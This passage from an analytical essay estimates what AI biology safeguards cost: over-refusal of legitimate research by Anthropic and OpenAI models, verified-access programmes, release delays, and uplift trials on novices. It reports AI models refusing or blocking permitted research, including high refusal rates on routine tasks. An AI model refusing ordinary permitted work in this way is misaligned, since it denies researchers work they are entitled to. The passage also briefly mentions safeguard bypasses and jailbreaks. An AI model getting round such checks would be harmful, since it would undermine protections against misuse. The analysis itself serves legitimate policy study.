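An 85% reduction in biology fallbacks across all users could leave professional researchers no better off. If 90 of every 100 biology fallbacks at launch involved health and education and 10 involved professional virology, Anthropic could remove 85 of the 90 and leave all 10 in place. Virologists would then be blocked as often as before, and their share of the remaining fallbacks would rise from a tenth to two-thirds. The real proportions are unknown, but the announcement fits this pattern. Fable 5 continued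 to fall back in virology, toxicology and molecular design, and Anthropic acknowledged that it "isn't yet usable for professional biology research and drug development".

Later versions brought little visible change for those researchers. In September, Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* said the new model took important steps to address customers' complaints, including those about safeguards. But Anthropic still warns on its help page for Fable 5 and 5.1 that a large fraction of dual-use biology queries may fall back. The page also adds drug design to the list of affected subjects and advises against using either model for professional biology. Fable 5.2, released in November, still blocked most biology research tasks.

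Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 differ only in their safeguards, so Anthropic's results for the two models give a rough idea of how much the remaining filters affect science in general. On Terminal-Bench-Science, a benchmark of scientific research by agents, Mythos scored 75.3% and Fable 74.6%. Anthropic attributes the gaps between the models' scores to tasks where Fable's safeguards intervene.

If Fable failed every task where a filter intervened, a gap of 0.7 percentage points would mean that the filters affected about 0.9% of the tasks. If those tasks instead went to a model as capable as Claude Opus 5.5, which scored 58.7%, the share would be about 4%. Both estimates assume that the affected tasks were of average difficulty, and a gap this small could also be partly chance. The filters seem to affect little of the scientific work in this benchmark.

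Anthropic published a score of 85.1% for Mythos 5.2 on designing proteins that bind to a chosen target, but no score for Fable 5.2. Anthropic's filters have blocked molecular design, among other subjects, since the launch of Fable 5, so an average over all of science can understate the problem for protein designers, just as an average over all users can understate it for biologists.

### Reports from scientists

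According to Digital Trends' summary of a Wall Street Journal investigation, Claude's restrictions interfered with researchers at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention who were working with information about a pathogen during an outbreak of hantavirus, which people usually catch from rodents. The summary doesn't specify which version of Claude the researchers used or how much time they lost, so it is evidence that a filter can hinder an outbreak response, but not that it made this outbreak worse.

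The same investigation found that OpenAI's executives were reluctant to have the company's models refuse large numbers of biology questions, because public-health workers and drug researchers rely on the models. This reluctance may help explain why OpenAI's models refused fewer of BioTIER's benign prompts than Anthropic's did. But GPT-5.5 still refused 44% of Routine tasks, which suggests that the executives' reluctance didn't protect professional users very well.

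Alexandra Sanderford, a safety leader at Anthropic, says in Ynetnews' *AI chatbots showed scientists how to make biological weapons, NYT reports* that the company accepts "some over-refusal out of an abundance of caution".

Sometimes even the company that blocks a scientist can't tell whether it made a mistake. In September 2026, for example, Anthropic reported possible weapons work, and the users it blocked were scientists, according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI*. One case involved a grant proposal to modify the mosquito-borne chikungunya virus to study traits such as how easily it transmits and how it evades the immune system.

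Tom's Guide's *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research* reports that Anthropic closed the accounts of researchers who had got around its geographic restrictions and disguised the purpose of their work. The company acted because of both the concealment and the sensitive subject. It could not determine what the researchers intended, and such research can have a legitimate purpose.

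When a model refuses users who hide their location and ask for help making a virus spread more easily, nobody can confidently record the refusal as either an over-refusal or a success. Some of these users may be honest scientists in countries that Anthropic doesn't serve. Benchmarks avoid this difficulty because specialists decide in advance which requests are legitimate. On ordinary traffic, a developer can treat nearly every refusal as a false alarm because serious attackers are so rare, but that assumption is much less safe for users like these.

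## What blocked research is worth and how much verified access restores

A scientist whose request is blocked loses only the difference in value between the full model's answer and the next best option, which might be the fallback model, another company's model, an open-weight model, or doing the work by hand. Counting the full value of the blocked answer would overstate the loss, often by several times.

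### One laboratory

The weekly loss for a laboratory is:

weekly loss = n × h × b × (1 − s) × v

Here n is the number of researchers, and h is the hours per week the model would save each of them if nothing were blocked. The filter blocks a share b of those savings, and the best substitute recovers a share s of the blocked savings. An hour of a researcher's time is worth v.

Suppose a laboratory has ten researchers and the model could save each of them five hours a week, or 50 hours in total. The filter blocks 20 of those hours, or 40%, which is close to the 44% of routine research tasks that GPT-5.5 or its filter refused in BioSecBench-Refusal. If a substitute preserves 70% of the blocked hours, the laboratory loses six hours a week. At $100 an hour, the loss is $600 a week, or $28,800 over a 48-week year. Counting all 20 blocked hours as lost would have given $96,000.

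Some evidence supports a figure of around 70% for the substitute. Anthropic's *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* (2026) compares two models at designing binders, which are proteins that attach to a chosen target, much as many medicines attach to a protein in the body. When the models worked on many targets at once, 26.7% of Claude Mythos Preview's designs bound, as did 22.6% of those from the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. The typical rate is 10% to 15%. If the baseline is the midpoint, 12.5%, Opus 4.8 achieved (22.6 − 12.5) ÷ (26.7 − 12.5), or about 71%, of Mythos Preview's improvement. Both models had the same 48 hours, so a laboratory would save about as much time with either.

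The gap is also small between newer models. Anthropic reports scores of 82.6% for Opus 5.5 and 85.1% for Mythos 5.2 on its binder-design test. But it ran Opus 5.5 without safeguards, and a substitute helps only if it accepts the task. If the substitute in the example refused half of the blocked tasks, s would fall to 35% and the laboratory would lose 13 hours a week instead of six. Using a competitor's model might work better, since models' refusal rates on BioSecBench-Refusal's routine tasks ranged from 7% to 74%.

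The loss varies enormously between fields. The table keeps ten researchers, five hours and $100, and uses assumed values for the rest.

| Laboratory | Share blocked (b) | Share the substitute preserves (s) | Hours lost per week | Yearly loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plant genetics | 5% | 80% | 0.5 | $2,400 |
| Mixed biomedical research | 40% | 70% | 6 | $28,800 |
| Virology | 90% | 30% | 31.5 | $151,200 |

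The formula leaves out the time people lose dealing with blocks. In *Censoring policies for Biology in the name of the 'Trusted Access'*, a thread on OpenAI's user forum, one researcher describes relying on Codex, the company's coding agent, to work overnight before a deadline, but it stopped with a warning about biological research. If each person in the mixed laboratory lost half an hour a week to rewording requests and restarting jobs, that would add five hours and nearly double the loss.

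If 100,000 researchers each lost as much as those in the mixed laboratory, the total loss would be $288 million a year. The computing cost of the filters was comparable, at $100 million to $500 million in the earlier example of a developer that spends $10 billion on inference.

### What developers claim about drug discovery

If AI models bring medicines to patients sooner, researchers' hours are a poor measure of the loss from blocked research. Anthropic makes ambitious claims about Claude's role in life-science research. Buntz (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude can run science experiments now*, quotes Zubair Jandali, Anthropic's commercial lead for healthcare and life sciences, as saying that Claude can "run the work" and not merely help with it.

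Anthropic tested whether models could design proteins that bind to chosen targets. The models worked almost unaided, with a long prompt, specialised protein-design software and a quota of 30 designs per target. Two outside companies, Adaptyv Bio and Twist Bioscience, made and tested the proteins. Of 1,320 designs against 15 targets, 354 bound, and the models succeeded against 14 of the targets. Against a protein called RBX1, 40% of Mythos Preview's designs bound when it worked on one target at a time, compared with 3.7% of the designs people had entered in a competition. Against maltose-binding protein, the testers confirmed binding for none of the 90 designs.

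The outside testing makes these counts fairly trustworthy, but Anthropic sells the models, chose the targets, wrote the prompt and picked the comparisons. Most of the targets were standard benchmarks that other groups had already studied closely. The models could also use up to 12,500 hours of high-end graphics processor time in a 48-hour session. At an assumed $2 an hour, that would cost $25,000, which many university laboratories couldn't afford.

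The higher hit rate probably matters less than the time saved. With a hit rate of 12.5%, a batch of 30 designs already has a 98% chance of containing at least one binder, if the designs succeed or fail independently. Specialists have historically needed weeks or months per target, whereas the models took a day or two. Laboratory testing afterwards still takes weeks.

More recently, Anthropic reported a 50% hit rate for Mythos 5.1, according to *Anthropic opens AI-powered biology research lab* (Deutscher, 2026), but the model produced only 12 candidates. With six successes out of 12, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 21% to 79%.

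Anthropic also tested Claude Opus 5 on routine chemical analysis, using a contract laboratory's raw data. The model processed one file in 23 minutes and another in 19, and its purity figure of 96.4% nearly matched the laboratory's 96.33%. Anthropic says a chemist typically needs 30 to 60 minutes per sample, but the laboratory's own records show about two minutes of hands-on work for each spectrum of the type in the first file. The laboratory took four days to finish its report, presumably because the sample spent most of that time waiting. The benefit was therefore mostly a shorter wait. Anyone can use this model, so biology filters on the strongest models needn't take that benefit away.

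Most of the outside support for the claims concerns what the models can do rather than how much faster a laboratory gets results. The Decoder's *Anthropic's new benchmark claims Claude can match human experts in bioinformatics* describes a benchmark of 99 problems built on real biological data. Mythos Preview solved 82.6% of the 76 that at least one human expert could solve, and about 30% of the 23 that defeated every expert. The drug companies Genentech and Roche developed a similar benchmark and got comparable results. On the hardest problems, though, Mythos Preview typically succeeded in only one or two of five attempts, so a scientist would need time to work out which answer to believe.

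Clinical results offer less support so far. Axios' *OpenAI launches new AI model for life sciences research* (2026) reports that, as of April 2026, no fully AI-designed drug had passed phase 3, the large trials that usually precede approval. This is only weak evidence against the newest models, because a drug designed with them this year couldn't have finished its trials yet.

Anthropic acknowledges that finding a strong binder is only the first step towards a drug, that small binders of this kind are not a standard type of medicine, and that many delays come from policy and operations. Its head of life sciences, Eric Kauderer-Abrams, told Reuters in an interview carried by Business Standard that the final test in biology will remain "real lab work" for a while.

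### How the loss grows if the claims are true

Deutscher says that developing a drug takes more than a decade. Suppose it takes 12 years and each successful drug is worth $1 billion a year to patients. In the mixed laboratory, the filter removed b × (1 − s), or 12%, of the time the model would have saved. We can apply the same 12% to two estimates of how much faster drugs would arrive.

In the cautious estimate, the model eliminates only three months of binder design. The filter then delays each drug by 12% of three months, or about 11 days, which costs patients $30 million per drug. In the ambitious estimate, the model makes four years of research before human trials ten times faster, which saves 3.6 years. The filter then delays each drug by 12% of 3.6 years, or about five months, which costs patients $432 million per drug.

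If this happened to 50 successful drugs a year, the total would be $1.5 billion in the cautious case and $21.6 billion in the ambitious one. Both are far more than the $288 million in lost hours. The larger total assumes the developers' optimism is justified. It is not a forecast, because nobody has shown a tenfold speed-up across all early research.

Anthropic has a commercial reason to emphasise how much its models help biologists. But the more the models help, the more biologists lose when its filters block legitimate work. Anthropic therefore can't consistently promise enormous speed-ups and treat over-refusal as a minor inconvenience.

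These totals also assume that drug companies face the same filters as everyone else. Many of them could apply for verified access. The loss that remains is:

remaining loss = original loss × (1 − a × u)

Here a is the share of the original loss that falls on people who get access, and u is the share of their loss that access removes. If a is 60% and u is 90%, verified access removes 54% of the loss, and the ambitious total falls from $21.6 billion to about $9.9 billion.

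### What applicants must show and what they get

OpenAI has separate access routes for its general models and its specialised one, and *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* covers the general models. Applicants must prove their identity, affiliation and authority to apply on behalf of an organisation. They must also describe a research purpose that fits the organisation's mission, and supply further documents if OpenAI asks.

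The approved uses include vaccine and drug development, public-health work, genomics, supervised teaching and biosecurity research, but customers may use the looser model only for the activities in their approved application. OpenAI can suspend access without a refund, and customers must report suspected misuse or unauthorised access within 24 hours.

The specialised model, GPT-Rosalind, has narrower entry requirements. Organisations with an Enterprise or Business agreement can request it, and OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* describes another plan for academic laboratories at US universities. Buying a subscription isn't enough in either case. *Request access* says the release is limited and some applicants may have to wait for a later round. *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* describes a scheme through which OpenAI also offers the model to vetted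 developers and government partners who work on defences against biological threats.

Biologists apply for access to Claude Mythos through the Life Sciences Verification Program. Anthropic developed the program with the US government and announced in September 2026 that it expected to open enrolment to scientists soon. By November, life scientists could apply for Mythos 5.2, which costs $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. Anthropic's usage policy still prohibits verified users from doing weapons work.

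Partly loosening safeguards may restore much less than it appears to. Anthropic's parallel programme for cybersecurity has several levels of access. Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) reports how Opus 5.5 performed at each level on a test of multistage attacks. Without special access, the safeguards blocked all 50 attempts at the first prompt. With access for defensive work, the model completed four attempts, and the safeguards interrupted the other 46. With access for authorised attack testing, the model completed 34 attempts, and the safeguards blocked none.

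The defensive level was supposed to block most of these tasks because they are attacks. But the results also show how a long task can fail when a filter blocks one step. For example, a biologist with permission for diagnostics might be unable to finish a project that involves modifying a virus. In that case, u would be low even though the biologist had passed every check.

### Who gets left out

In the OpenAI forum thread, people who describe themselves as researchers complain that they can't apply as individuals. One, who says they are a virologist in Taiwan, pays for a personal account because their university has no budget for an institutional one. They say a filter blocked a question about how acidity changes inside cells during an enterovirus infection. A user who mentions the difficulties of scientists in Brazil argues that the restrictions add a barrier for countries that already lack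 equipment and software. The posts are unverified, and dissatisfied users are more likely to write them, but the complaints match OpenAI's published terms, which require applicants to be able to speak for an organisation.

Poorer laboratories may also lose more when a filter blocks them. Suppose a model could save each researcher eight hours a week at a laboratory that can't afford a data specialist, and substitutes recover only 40% of any blocked savings. If the laboratory has ten researchers and the filter blocks 40% of the savings, it loses 19.2 hours a week, over three times as much as the mixed laboratory. If an hour of research costs $30 there, the loss is worth $576, slightly less than the mixed laboratory's $600. Valuing time at local wages therefore makes a much larger loss of research time look slightly smaller.

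National restrictions can exclude people regardless of their institution. In June 2026, the US government temporarily restricted exports of Mythos 5 and Fable 5, essentially banning foreign users from both models, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. A laboratory outside the US that relied on either model would have lost access even if Anthropic trusted it.

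One reply to the fairness objection comes from Wybitul (2025), who argues in *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* that a developer can ask for credentials only where it would otherwise refuse, so honest users gain an option and lose nothing. This is right as long as the filter stays the same. But a developer with an access programme may feel freer to block more for everybody else, and Wybitul also proposes refusing ambiguous requests by default in some fields. He estimates that demanding verification for every question about pathogens would affect only 0.85% of queries, though that could include nearly all of a virologist's queries.

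Another reply is that institutions provide supervision that individuals can't. An employer can check someone's background, notice odd behaviour and limit what anyone can do alone. This is a good reason to prefer institutions, but not to prefer rich ones, because a university can supervise its staff properly and still be unable to afford an enterprise contract.

Developers could do more to separate those two requirements. A doctoral student in the forum thread suggests reviewing individual researchers every year, using a background check, transcripts, grant records and publications. Wybitul recommends temporary manual approval for people whose countries lack the usual certifications. Either measure would admit some of the excluded scientists, though their expertise wouldn't prove that they have good intentions.

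Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists* describes an initial 10,000 seats for scientists, for which principal investigators at academic and nonprofit institutions can register. These cheaper subscriptions help laboratories with small budgets use Claude, but a researcher who needs Mythos for virology still has to go through the verification programme.

### What verification costs

Wybitul estimates that existing services can verify a user's identity for a one-time cost of under $2, or less than $200,000 for 100,000 people. Checking an institution takes longer. If the applicant and the developer together spent 30 hours of staff time on each application, at $100 an hour, vetting 1,000 institutions would cost $3 million.

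Compliance after approval could cost more. OpenAI asks customers to confirm that they have channels for reporting misconduct, controls against malicious insiders, and a named person who oversees access. If this took a tenth of the time of a $150,000-a-year employee, it would cost each institution $15,000 a year. A university can spread that over dozens of laboratories, but for an independent ten-person laboratory it is more than half of the $28,800 that the filter costs it, so the laboratory might reasonably not apply.

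Waiting for access adds to these losses. For its cybersecurity programme, Anthropic aims to answer applications for defensive access within a few days, while reviews for attack testing may take a few weeks. If a biology review took three weeks, the virology laboratory in the table would lose about $9,450, at $3,150 a week. It would have lost more because the biology programme opened late. Fable 5 came out in June, and most scientists still couldn't enrol in September. Over those three months, the laboratory would have lost about $41,000.

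The most serious risk of verified access is misuse, either by an approved scientist with bad intentions or by an outsider who steals an approved account. Suppose a programme has 20,000 users, and each year one in 100,000 turns malicious and one in 1,000 has an account stolen. It would then have a malicious user about once every five years, but 20 stolen accounts a year. Most thieves would probably want data or free computing, but on these assumptions account security still deserves at least as much attention as background checks.

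OpenAI lists controls that address both dangers. Background checks and separation of duties make it harder for one person to act alone, and periodic reviews of who has access can remove forgotten accounts. The scheme's weak point is that it relies on customers to describe their own controls accurately. OpenAI's terms also make most customers pay for claims by third parties if someone uses their access in breach of the rules. This gives a university a reason to be careful, but the damage from a pandemic would exceed what any university could pay. Anthropic keeps Mythos conversations for 30 days by default, which lets it investigate suspicious use.

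A rough break-even calculation gives the most insider risk that verified access could add and still be worthwhile. If 20,000 users each regained 90% of the $2,880 a year that a researcher in the mixed laboratory loses, the programme would restore about $52 million of research a year. Subtracting $18 million for applications and compliance leaves $34 million in the first year. If a catastrophe would cost $1 trillion, verified access is worthwhile only if it raises the yearly chance of a catastrophe by less than about 1 in 30,000. If all the users were virologists with losses like those in the table, the limit would be about 1 in 4,000. Virologists gain the most from access, but they also have the skills that would make a malicious insider most dangerous, so a developer can't assume the higher limit is easier to meet.

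## What it costs to release a model later

A late release affects everyone who would have used the model, while an over-broad filter mostly hurts biologists. The delay can also cost the developer more than the filters do. In the example below, a one-week delay costs a large developer about $125 million in revenue, while a year of running filters costs $100 million, assuming a 1% overhead on $10 billion of inference.

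### Which work holds up a launch

Before launching a model, developers test what it can do in biology, train classifiers, pay people to attack the safeguards and give outside reviewers access. Much of this work can overlap with other preparations.

Capability tests require a nearly finished model, but not the final version. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) tested OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss using a near-final checkpoint, a copy of the model saved late in training. Work on classifiers can start even earlier, because the rules about dangerous content and most of the training examples don't depend on the new model. A probe does depend on the new model, but it usually takes little compute to train.

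Red-teaming is harder to start early, because the attackers need the model and its filters working together. If they find a serious weakness, the developer has to fix it and test again.

Outside review can run alongside this work. For example, the review described in SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) took less than three weeks, including the time to fix a weakness it found. SecureBio got access to the model on 26 October and sent its first findings four days later. With the biology classifiers switched off, the model refused only 2.1% of requests for help evading DNA order screening, whereas earlier models had refused all of them. OpenAI supplied a corrected version by 6 November, SecureBio delivered its final report on 13 November, and OpenAI released the model on 17 November.

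Only work that finishes after everything else delays a launch:

delay due to biology = launch date with biosecurity work − launch date without it

Suppose a model needs six weeks of biosecurity work: one week of capability tests, then two of adjusting the classifiers, then three of red-teaming. If the other launch preparations happen at the same time and take five weeks, the biosecurity work delays the launch by only one week. Preparing the classifiers earlier would remove that delay.

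Some of the other preparations may be outside the developer's control. The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it* describes a June 2026 executive order that asks companies to give the US government new models 30 days before general release. Biosecurity work that fits into those 30 days adds no delay.

Problems found late delay a release the most, because no other work remains to be done alongside the fix. According to Bloomberg Businessweek, in February 2025, when the release of Claude 3.7 Sonnet was only days away, senior safety staff at Anthropic warned Amodei that the model might help people create bioweapons without the right safeguards.

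Extra staff can shorten the work. In the month before Fable 5's launch, Anthropic doubled the number of people working on its cybersecurity safeguards by moving staff from other teams. Assigning 50 more engineers to biology safeguards for two months, at $500,000 a year each, would cost a developer about $4.2 million. If delay costs $125 million a week, launching one day earlier would more than cover that. However, new people don't always speed up a project, and the projects they leave would suffer.

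### Which delays biology caused

Anthropic would have had to delay Fable 5 to wait for a narrower biology filter, which it says would have taken "weeks or months". It instead launched the model with a broad filter on 9 June 2026 and released the narrower one on 7 August, so eight weeks is a reasonable estimate of the delay it avoided. The team might have finished sooner if the launch had depended on it. But a filter precise enough for professional biologists would have taken much longer, since Anthropic still lacked one in November.

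OpenAI postponed the release of gpt-oss in 2025, probably in part because of concerns about biology. On 11 July, its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that the model would not come out the following week as planned. The Decoder's *OpenAI delays release of open-weight model indefinitely over safety concerns* (2025) reports that he wanted more time for safety tests and a review of "high-risk areas", and gave no new date. OpenAI released the model on 5 August, about three weeks late.

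Altman didn't name biology, but Wallace and colleagues tested the worst that attackers could do with the model in biology and cybersecurity, and their results contributed to the decision to release it. Nobody outside OpenAI knows how much of the three weeks each subject took. Altman had also postponed the model in June, but ActuIA's *OpenAI delays launch of its open weight reasoning model again* reports that he attributed that delay to an unexpected technical breakthrough, so it wasn't a safety delay.

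OpenAI couldn't have used Anthropic's solution. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can launch with a crude filter and improve it later, but one that publishes the weights can't recall them once people have downloaded them. As OpenAI's Aidan Clark put it, "This one can't be deprecated." To get more time for testing, OpenAI had to publish the weights later.

On 12 June 2026, the US government barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after Amazon researchers found a way around Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company couldn't verify users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Anthropic also found that several weaker models could identify the same software vulnerabilities as Fable 5. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. The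 19-day suspension wasn't a cost of biosecurity safeguards, but it gives some idea of what customers and a developer lose when a frontier model is unavailable.

Anthropic announced two separate delays in November 2026. Johnson (2026), *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, quotes Amodei as saying that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models until it improved its misuse classifiers. He didn't specify whether the problem was biology, cybersecurity or both. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that Anthropic also moved the start of training for its next model from November to January to improve security and alignment (making a model act in line with human values and intentions). The six weeks in Johnson's headline refer to this training delay, so they shouldn't be counted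 as a biosecurity cost.

### What a week costs the developer

The developer's weekly loss is the revenue the new model would have added:

weekly loss = share of revenue the model adds × yearly revenue ÷ 52

Suppose the model would add 10% to a run rate (current revenue scaled up to a full year) of $65 billion. Each week of delay would then mean $125 million in lost revenue (0.10 × $65 billion ÷ 52).

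A run rate of $65 billion is realistic for Anthropic. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, gives its revenue for the third quarter of 2026 as $16.8 billion, or about $67 billion a year. The value of a week depends heavily on the date because the company is growing so fast. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*, reports $16.3 billion for the whole first half of the year. At that pace, the same week would have been worth about $63 million.

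The 10% is an assumption, and the result is proportional to it. The table uses the $65 billion run rate.

| Revenue the model adds | One week | Three weeks | Eight weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | $25 million | $75 million | $200 million |
| 10% | $125 million | $375 million | $1 billion |
| 30% | $375 million | $1.1 billion | $3 billion |

Under the 10% assumption, launching Fable 5 with a broad filter instead of waiting eight weeks gained Anthropic about $1 billion in revenue, minus whatever it lost from biologists frustrated by the filter.

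At Anthropic's third-quarter adjusted operating margin of 11%, losing $125 million of revenue would mean losing about $14 million of profit. That estimate is probably too low, because a delay doesn't reduce salaries and Anthropic can't cancel most of its computing contracts. But the company could use the idle chips for research, so the true loss is somewhere between $14 million and $125 million.

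A delay may also drive customers away. Amodei calls six weeks "substantial" because leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If customers who provide 1% of revenue left for a year because of a six-week delay, the developer would lose $650 million on top of the $750 million from the delay itself.

The June suspension apparently did little lasting damage. FutureSearch's *How the Claude Fable Ban Shifts the Anthropic IPO and Valuation Forecast* (2026) kept its forecast of Anthropic's May 2027 run rate at $93 billion after the ban, mainly because Anthropic's other models stayed available. It lowered its estimate of the chance that Anthropic would go public by late May 2027 from about 88% to 78%, but Anthropic went public in November 2026.

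This is a forecast rather than a measurement, and it doesn't rule out a sizeable loss. At $125 million a week, 19 days would cost about $340 million. That is about half a percent of a $65 billion run rate, which is too small to notice in a forecast that ranged from $58 billion to about $149 billion.

### What a week costs everyone else

The developer's loss can be larger or smaller than society's. If a customer switches from Anthropic to OpenAI for a week, Anthropic's loss is OpenAI's gain, and the customer still gets most of the work done. On the other hand, people often get more value from a model than they pay for. As with blocked research, only the gain over the next best option counts:

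weekly social loss = users' benefit from the new model − their benefit from existing models

Suppose a new model would save ten million users two hours each per week, and existing models already save them 1.8 hours. At $50 an hour, the new model's benefit is $1 billion a week, but existing models provide $900 million of it. A week's delay therefore costs users $100 million.

The loss depends on how good the substitutes are. If existing models saved only 1.5 hours, it would be $250 million. When Anthropic suspended Fable 5, its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) confirmed that all its other models remained available, so most customers could go back to the models they had used a few days earlier.

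Substitutes for a delayed model may be much worse for the most difficult work. Scientific American's *The U.S. restricted Anthropic’s powerful Fable model* reports that Mozilla found 271 vulnerabilities in its Firefox browser using Claude Mythos Preview, whereas earlier work with Opus 4.6 found 22 security-sensitive bugs. These results suggest that an average across all users can hide large losses for a few, though the two projects weren't a controlled comparison.

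Delaying gpt-oss probably hurt OpenAI more than it hurt users. In *OpenAI delays its first open-source AI model in years challenging DeepSeek*, Phillips connects the delay with OpenAI's difficulty keeping pace with Chinese developers of open models. Users could get open-weight models from those developers in the meantime.

An estimate based on hours saved at work also leaves out medical benefits. If each successful drug is worth $1 billion a year to patients, as assumed earlier, a release delay that set back 50 such drugs by one day would cost patients $137 million. But a delay doesn't add this cost if the alternative is to release the model with a filter that blocks drug research anyway.

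The loss also depends on whether the delay pushes back later models. If the next model still comes out on its original date, users lose one week of the current model's advantage. If every later launch also moves back a week, they lose a week of each new model's advantage. With four launches a year and the same $100 million loss on each, a week's delay would cost $400 million a year for as long as the schedule stayed a week behind.

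### Restricting some users instead of delaying everyone

A broad filter lets most people use a new model while biologists wait for a better filter. Suppose the new model would give users $100 million a week in value beyond what they get from existing models, and biology accounts for 5% of that. Delaying the release eight weeks to build the better filter would cost users $800 million. Releasing the model immediately with a filter that blocks all biology would cost them $5 million a week, or $40 million over the same period.

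The restriction costs a twentieth as much per week as the delay, so it could last 20 times as long before it cost more. In this example, that limit is 160 weeks, or about three years. If biology accounted for 20% of the gain, the limit would be 40 weeks.

Restrictions can easily outlast the delay they replace, because the developer has less reason to hurry. It loses $125 million a week while the model is unreleased, but only about $6 million a week after launching with restrictions, if biology accounts for 5% of the new revenue. Developers sometimes loosen filters anyway. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) found that the share of benign biology prompts answered by one Anthropic model rose in early November, but only from about 37% to 57%.

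A broad filter can also replace a delayed release only if it is hard to get past. Anthropic explains that breadth helps against minor jailbreaks because an attacker who gets slightly past the boundary often reaches only the safety margin, where the requests are probably harmless. But a universal jailbreak would get past a broad filter just as it would a narrow one, whereas the public can't jailbreak a model that the developer hasn't released.

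Staged release limits who can use a model instead of which subjects it will help with. Anthropic first gave Mythos 5 to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for defensive cybersecurity. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models went through a government preview before their wider release in July 2026, according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*. Starting with a small group gives the developer time to find weaknesses before attackers can get access to the model.

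If customers who account for 60% of the benefit got access immediately and everyone else waited eight weeks, the delay would cost $320 million instead of $800 million. The saving is largest when the developer admits its biggest customers first, so small laboratories and individual researchers are likely to wait longest. A developer could make this fairer by reserving some early places for them, which would add little to the total cost.

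## How much risk an unprotected model would add

Researchers have to estimate p, the yearly chance of catastrophe that an unprotected model would add, because nobody can observe it directly. They measure how much AI helps people with parts of the work a biological attack requires, then estimate how much more likely an attack becomes when more people can do those parts.

### A trial in a real laboratory

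Active Site, a nonprofit that evaluates AI in biology, ran the largest public trial of this kind in the summer of 2025 (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*). The researchers gave 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, eight weeks to complete tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence. They randomly assigned 76 to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The models ran without safety classifiers, so the trial comes close to measuring what an unprotected model adds.

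Participants had a fully equipped laboratory but no written protocols, and nobody taught them laboratory techniques. They had to choose the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The core sequence was growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a harmless virus.

Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the core sequence, compared with five of the 76 with only the internet (6.6%). AI seemed to help most with growing cells, where 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group. This difference was just short of statistical significance. The AI group also succeeded about six days sooner. When the researchers divided the work into 22 steps, the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them.

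In an analysis added after the planned ones, the researchers combined all five of the trial's tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI makes a novice about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task. The 95% interval runs from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI could have no effect or even reduce the chance of success, although the estimated probability that it helps is 85.5%. For the whole sequence, the same model's estimate is only 1.32 times, rather than the nearly threefold gain that would result if the 1.4 applied independently to each of the three core tasks.

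The AI models were least useful for assembling DNA, because they often gave participants incorrect sequences and recommended the wrong materials. The AI group submitted its first requests for materials sooner, but it was no more likely to request the right ones. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real benefit from AI. It would have needed roughly 250 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of the completion rate from 6.6% to 13.2%. The trial is better evidence against a very large effect, because the 95% interval for the difference in completion rates runs from about 10 percentage points lower with AI to about 7 points higher.

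The trial also can't show what the models of 2026 would do for novices, or what any model would do for a trained biologist. An attacker might persist for longer than the trial's eight weeks, which would make success more likely. But the participants didn't have to find a laboratory, buy materials without attracting attention, or release anything.

### Larger gains at the computer

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found a much larger effect when novices only had to answer questions and solve problems on a computer. On eight sets of biology tasks, novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with the internet alone (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). Those with AI could use several models and compare the answers, and the longest tasks allowed up to 13 hours. Most participants (89.6%) reported little difficulty getting dual-use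 information despite the models' safeguards.

One of the eight sets was the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers how to fix experiments that have gone wrong. According to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*, leading experts averaged 22% on the portions they took, novices with AI scored 28%, and the latest models scored 55% to 61% on their own. Zhang and colleagues also found that models alone often beat the novices using them. A user better at getting answers out of a model could therefore gain more than these novices did.

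The comparison with experts makes the novices look somewhat better than they should, because the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question. The study also had only 57 participants, and everyone knew whether they had AI, which may have affected how hard they tried. A few people found some of the test questions online.

The two results are compatible because the studies tested different things. Most of the computer tasks test whether someone can find the right answer. A score of 28% is higher than the experts' 22%, but nearly three-quarters of the answers are still wrong, and in a laboratory a single wrong answer can ruin weeks of work. Someone growing cells also has to keep them free of contamination and notice when they look unhealthy. Zhang and colleagues' results are good evidence that AI can supply knowledge that novices lack. Hong and colleagues' results suggest that this knowledge,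 at the quality available in mid-2025, wasn't enough to help many more novices complete the laboratory work.

### What developers say about newer models

Developers have made stronger claims about models they released after these studies. In August 2026, Anthropic wrote that Fable 5 could outperform experts on some highly complex biological tasks and give a malicious actor "significant uplift". Anthropic cited its own capability assessments but didn't quantify the uplift in the announcement. "Significant uplift" could mean that an attacker's chance of success doubles, or that it rises from one in a million to one in a hundred thousand.

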